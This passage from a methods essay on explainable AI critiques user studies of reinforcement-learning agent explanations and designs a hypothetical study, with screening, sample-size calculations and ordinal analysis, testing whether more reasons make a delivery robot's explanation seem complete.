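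The 96 participants first guessed which of two things the agent, Jade, would do, such as getting wood from a sparse forest or a dense one. One group then read that she chose the sparse forest and would next prioritise a table, a stone pickaxe and stones, whereas the dense forest would have made her think about her health and dangerous zombies. A second group read only that the agent's value was 6.99 for one forest and 5.59 for the other. A third group saw only the correct answer. Everyone then made a prediction about a later situation and ranked the factors behind the first choice by their importance to Jade.

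| What participants saw | Correct before | Correct after | Error in the ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest influences | 40.6% | 71.9% | 1.19 |
| The agent's values | 28.1% | 28.1% | 3.09 |
| Only the correct answer | 37.5% | 34.4% | 3.63 |

People who had read about the influences did significantly better on both tasks, but these tasks suited their explanation. The ranking concerned the same choice they had just read about, so they could answer partly from memory. The later prediction may also have been easier for them, because they had already read what Jade would prioritise next. Alabdulkarim and colleagues argue that the explanation didn't reveal the answers, since many participants also used other information. But 41 of the group's 96 written answers relied only on the explanation, and people can overlook an answer that an explanation contains.

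Despite this large gain, the completeness ratings didn't differ significantly. If they varied about as much as in the first study, a difference of less than about 0.8 points would not have been significant, so a modest effect may have gone undetected. The only significant difference was in ratings of whether the explanation had sufficient detail. According to the text, people found the influences more detailed than the values, but the printed averages of 3.33 and 4.06 show the opposite. Either the averages are in the wrong order or a lower number meant stronger agreement, so the result is hard to use.

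The explanations also left out more than the researchers suggest, because the method selects only the strongest influences during the action and the five steps after it. The example about the forests therefore omits the diamond, even though finding it was worth 50 points to Jade and no other achievement was worth more than 1.

One participant in this group wrote that the descriptions covered what Jade was doing, "but not necessarily why". The person who got every answer right but could make no sense of Jade's motivation also complained of not knowing her goal. Both had read several true reasons of a kind that people could use, but they seem to have also wanted to know the goal, which the causal explanations of StarCraft always included. This could be why completeness ratings rose significantly in the StarCraft study and not in the Jade study. But the two studies also differed in their games,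 tasks and other explanations, and neither group of researchers tested the same explanation with and without the goal.

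## Running a study that isolates completeness

To learn what extra reasons contribute, a researcher has to give different people the same explanation with more or fewer reasons and keep everything else constant. The delivery robot's detour is a suitable example because its five reward differences form a full list. The following study is hypothetical, but many of its steps avoid problems that weakened real studies.

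### Choosing people who don't know AI

A study that makes a claim about ward staff should recruit ward staff. One hospital is unlikely to have enough of them, so the researcher recruits at several and shows every participant a video of the junction, including the stairs, the visitors on the landing and the patients' rooms. Online recruitment would be quicker, but people who have never worked on a ward may miss gaps that a nurse would spot.

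The researcher also has to keep out people with training in AI, who may judge explanations differently. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 students on an AI course with 83 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk who knew nothing about AI or programming. Both groups watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots made identical moves, all from one trained agent, but commented on them differently. One gave reasons in everyday language, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed its Q-values without labels. Participants then ranked the robots on five questions:

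| Question | Students: reasons or announcements? | Non-experts: reasons or announcements? | Non-experts: announcements or numbers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understandable | Reasons | No clear preference (p = 0.187) | Announcements |
| Confidence in the robot | Reasons | No clear preference (p = 0.362) | Announcements |
| Second chance after a failure | Reasons | No clear preference (p = 0.083) | Announcements |
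| Friendly | Reasons | Reasons | Announcements |
| Intelligent | Reasons | No clear preference | No clear preference |

The evidence that non-experts can't tell a reason from a bare announcement is mixed. A regression of the same rankings, in the paper's appendix, finds that non-experts ranked the reasons significantly higher on every question except confidence. The regression may overstate the significance of these differences, because the paper doesn't mention accounting for the dependence between one person's three ranks.

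The written comments show more clearly how the groups differed. Non-experts valued the announcements because they confirmed that the robot was doing what it said. Some took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them. Students often believed the numbers would help them debug the robot, although few understood what the numbers meant. Averaging results across the two groups could therefore misrepresent both.

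The groups also differed in that one consisted of students and the other of online workers. Researchers cannot randomly assign people an AI background. All participants were 25 or younger, and none rated completeness.

Ehsan and colleagues screened people with five multiple-choice questions, two about programming and three about AI. People counted as non-experts if they got at most one right, rated their knowledge of both subjects as "No knowledge", and had never taken an AI class. The hospital study could copy most of this, but each question had four options, so a complete novice who guessed every answer would have a 37% chance of getting two or more right and being excluded. An "I don't know" option would reduce this problem. A nurse who once learned some programming but knows no AI is still an end user, so only the AI questions should count. The researcher shouldn't announce the criteria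 in advance, because people who want the payment could pretend to know nothing.

### Fixing the reasons and the right answers

Before writing any explanation, the researcher fixes the list of reasons: +6 for on-time delivery, +4 for the stairs, +1 for the floor, −6.5 for battery and −0.5 for noise. The researcher then checks that these are the robot's real reasons. In a simulator, the robot takes each route from the junction a thousand times and follows its learned policy afterwards, while a program adds up the discounted rewards of each type. The average differences between the routes should be close to the values on the list. A large gap suggests that the learned values don't measure what their labels describe, as with the older HRA method.

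The researcher then changes one thing at a time. For example, if nobody is on the landing, the robot should switch to the short way. If it doesn't, the value for on-time delivery is probably wrong, or something is missing from the list.

These runs also provide the right answers for the test. Suppose noise costs the corridor a quarter of a point for each sleeping patient, and two patients were asleep during the detour. The researcher could ask which way the robot will go in four new situations. The last two columns show what people would probably answer if they used only the stairs, or only delivery, stairs and battery:

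| Situation | Total for the corridor | Robot's route | Using one reason | Using three reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody on the landing, two patients asleep | −2 | Short way | Corridor | Short way |
| Visitors on the landing, 20 patients asleep | −0.5 | Short way | Corridor | Corridor |
| Visitors on the landing, eight patients asleep | +2.5 | Corridor | Corridor | Corridor |
| Visitors on the landing, nobody asleep, a gate across the top step | +0.5 | Corridor | Short way | Short way |

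People who know one reason should get one answer right, those who know three should get two, and those who know all five should get all four. Anyone who always gives the same answer gets two right. A gate with two patients asleep would make a bad question, because the total would be exactly zero and neither route would be correct.

Gyevnar and Towers recommend including people who receive no explanation, to see whether their answers are close to random or biased. A pilot with a few dozen such people would be enough to spot a serious problem. If they average well above two, the questions are too easy to answer by common sense.

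### Writing the versions

The researcher writes three versions of the explanation, each with five sentences of about the same length:

| Version | Reasons | Irrelevant facts | Weight covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reason | Stairs | Four | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Three reasons | Delivery, stairs, battery | Two | 16.5 of 18 (92%) |
| Five reasons | All | None | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Every reason follows the same pattern as this one: "The corridor avoids the top step, where the robot could fall (4 points for the corridor)." The sentence about noise gives the penalty per sleeping patient and the number asleep. A uniform style matters because people also react to personality. In the lava study, the robot that gave reasons also made jokes, and participants said they liked it for its humour.

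The irrelevant facts keep the explanation's length constant. They must be true, and could include the robot's height or colour. They belong under a separate heading, "About the robot", because people could mistake them for reasons if they appeared among the reasons, and the explanation would no longer be correct. The tone the robot plays on arrival would be a poor choice, since it might make people think of noise.

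The list also needs a neutral heading, such as "Points for and against the corridor". "The reasons were" would make the shorter versions false, and "Some of the reasons were" would reveal that something is missing. The explanation shouldn't give the overall total of +4, because people who add up the three reasons get 3.5 and may notice the gap.

Irrelevant facts can annoy readers, and the version with one reason has the most of them. A fourth group should therefore read the reason about the stairs with no added facts. If this group gives clearly higher ratings than the group that reads the same reason with four facts, the added text is affecting the ratings, and the comparison between one reason and five is unreliable.

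This design still can't fully separate the number of reasons from their weight. Going from three reasons to five adds only 1.5 of the 18 units, so if ratings don't rise at that step, the last two reasons may have been too small to matter.

### From training to the final question

All participants first learn that the robot adds up the points for and against a route. They practise on an example that involves none of the five reasons, then answer questions such as whether the robot takes a route with 3 points for it and 5 against. Anyone who fails twice leaves the study, and a computer then randomly assigns the others to a version. If participants answered these questions after reading their version, the five-reason group might lose more of its weaker readers, which would make its understanding of the robot look better than it is.

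Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group contains far more people who know the building well. The computer should assign individuals rather than whole wards, because colleagues often think alike. Assigning wards of 20 people whose answers are mildly similar (an intracluster correlation of 0.05) would require 1.95 times as many participants, according to Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*. The researcher also has to ask participants not to discuss the study until everyone has finished.

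Each person sees only one version, because seeing both would make omissions easier to spot than they are on the ward. This design needs many more participants than one in which everyone sees both, for which Naqvi and colleagues calculate that 34 people can be enough.

Participants rate the explanation before they take the test, because a difficult question can make people realise that they lack information. They don't learn their scores until the end, so the scores can't influence the ratings either. The explanation stays on the screen during the test so that participants who get a long list aren't at a disadvantage from having more to remember.

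The final question asks participants which reasons the explanation gave, and the options include some false ones. It comes last because the options would reveal reasons that some participants hadn't read. If participants given five reasons recognise no more of them than participants given one, they probably didn't read the explanation properly.

### How many people to recruit

Before collecting data, the researcher publishes a plan that names one main rating and one main test. The rating is how strongly participants agree, from 1 to 5, that the explanation of the agent's choice seems complete. The test counts how many of four predictions each participant gets right. The study can also measure satisfaction and workload as secondary results.

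*Statistical primer* gives a formula for the number of people needed in each of two equal groups:

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² ÷ Δ²

Here Δ is the smallest difference worth finding, in this case half a point, and σ is the standard deviation of the ratings, which the researcher assumes to be 1. The value of z₁ is 1.960 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which limits the risk of a false alarm. The value of z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a true half-point difference 80% of the time. This gives

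n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 62.8

or 63 people per group. The formula treats the standard deviation as known, but the usual t-test has to estimate it from the data, which raises the number to 64. The first *Frogger* study by Ehsan and colleagues had two groups of exactly this size. With 30 people per group, as in Madumal and colleagues' StarCraft study, a true difference of half a standard deviation would be significant slightly less than half the time.

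Three versions allow three comparisons: one reason with three, three with five, and one with five. Dividing 0.05 by three to correct for multiple comparisons raises z₁ to 2.394 and the number of people needed to about 85 per group. If the only planned comparison is between one reason and five, 64 per group are enough. If an improvement in either the rating or the test would count as success, there are six comparisons, and the study needs about 99 people per group.

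Including the group that reads no irrelevant facts, the study needs 4 × 85 = 340 people. If one in ten drops out, the researcher has to recruit 378.

Half a point is a reasonable target but may be optimistic. Naqvi and colleagues suggest starting with half a standard deviation when nobody knows what difference matters, because changes of about that size tend to be noticeable on many patient questionnaires. But they report that in health education, two active teaching methods often differ by only 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations. If the true difference in completeness ratings were 0.3 points, a study with 85 people per group would detect it only about a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 234 people per group.

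Earlier studies are a poor guide to the likely difference because published differences tend to be too large. Small studies mostly reach significance when they overestimate an effect. A pilot can't reliably estimate the difference either, but it can show how much ratings vary. If the standard deviation is 1.2, the number of people needed per group rises from 85 to about 122.

### Ratings are ordered categories

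The formula assumes the steps between ratings are equal. *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, a tutorial, warns that this assumption can distort the size of effects and increase error rates. Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, recommend ordered-probit models instead. These assume that each person's impression lies on a continuous line and that four thresholds divide the line into five ratings. The researcher can then estimate how far additional reasons shift people's impressions without assuming that the thresholds are evenly spaced.

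Some researchers defend the use of averages and t-tests for such ratings. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, consider a different problem more fundamental: a comparison of typical values can hide how the ratings are distributed. The following invented results show how this could happen in the hospital study:

| Rating for completeness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
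| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reason | 10% | 30% | 5% | 15% | 40% | 3.45 |
| Five reasons | 5% | 10% | 30% | 45% | 10% | 3.45 |

The averages are identical, but 40% of people given one reason rated the explanation 1 or 2, compared with 15% of those given five. Perhaps nurses who know the landing noticed the gap, while the others found the short explanation clear. An ordered-probit model could also miss this difference if it only allows the whole distribution to shift up or down. Schnuerch and colleagues therefore test whether one group's ratings are higher across the whole scale before comparing typical values. The researcher should at least report how many people chose each rating.

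### Reading the results

If ratings and test scores both rise with more reasons, the researcher can claim that adding true reasons made the explanation seem more complete and helped people predict the robot. The claim applies only to similar users and this choice, so a study of another junction would make it stronger. The result doesn't show that the people who gave the highest ratings understood the most. To test that, the researcher has to compare ratings and scores among people who read the same version.

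If only the test scores rise, the researcher can claim that the additional reasons improved understanding, but not that they made the explanation seem more complete. People who didn't get those reasons didn't notice a gap, so researchers would need something other than completeness ratings to check whether reasons are missing, at least for explanations like these.

If ratings rise but scores stay the same, the study supports only the claim that people found the fuller explanation more complete. The researcher should then look for why scores didn't change. People who recognised noise as one of the reasons but got the question about 20 sleeping patients wrong may have struggled with the arithmetic. The researcher should also compare the ratings with those from the group that read about the stairs without irrelevant facts, because annoyance at those facts could have lowered the ratings of the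 shorter versions.

If neither rises, completeness may still make a difference. With 85 people per group and a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin of error for the difference between groups is about 0.3 points. If the measured difference were 0.1, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.4, so the researcher could claim that any gain in ratings is probably smaller than half a point. If it were 0.3, the range would run from zero to 0.6, and the researcher couldn't rule out either no gain or a gain of more than half a point.

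Scores could also rise from one reason to three and then fall with five, which would suggest that the full list was too much for people. Comparing only the shortest and longest versions could miss this pattern.

### Checking someone else's claim

These questions can help in judging a claim that an explanation is complete and satisfactory:

1. Does "complete" mean that all the reasons are there, or that users think so? Ratings can support only the second claim.
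2. Who drew up the list of reasons, and what could they have missed?
3. How did the researchers check that the reasons are the agent's real ones?
4. How many of the listed reasons appear in the text that users read, and how much weight do they cover?
5. Do the participants resemble the intended users, and how did the researchers screen them for knowledge of AI?
6. What else differed between the explanations, such as length, layout or the kind of reason?
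7. Which exact statement about completeness or satisfaction did users rate, and did they already know their test scores?
8. Could someone pass the test without knowing the reasons that the shorter explanation leaves out?
9. Did the researchers name their main results in advance, and did they have enough people? Detecting half a standard deviation between two groups takes about 64 in each.
10. If they report no difference, does the margin of error rule out one that would matter?
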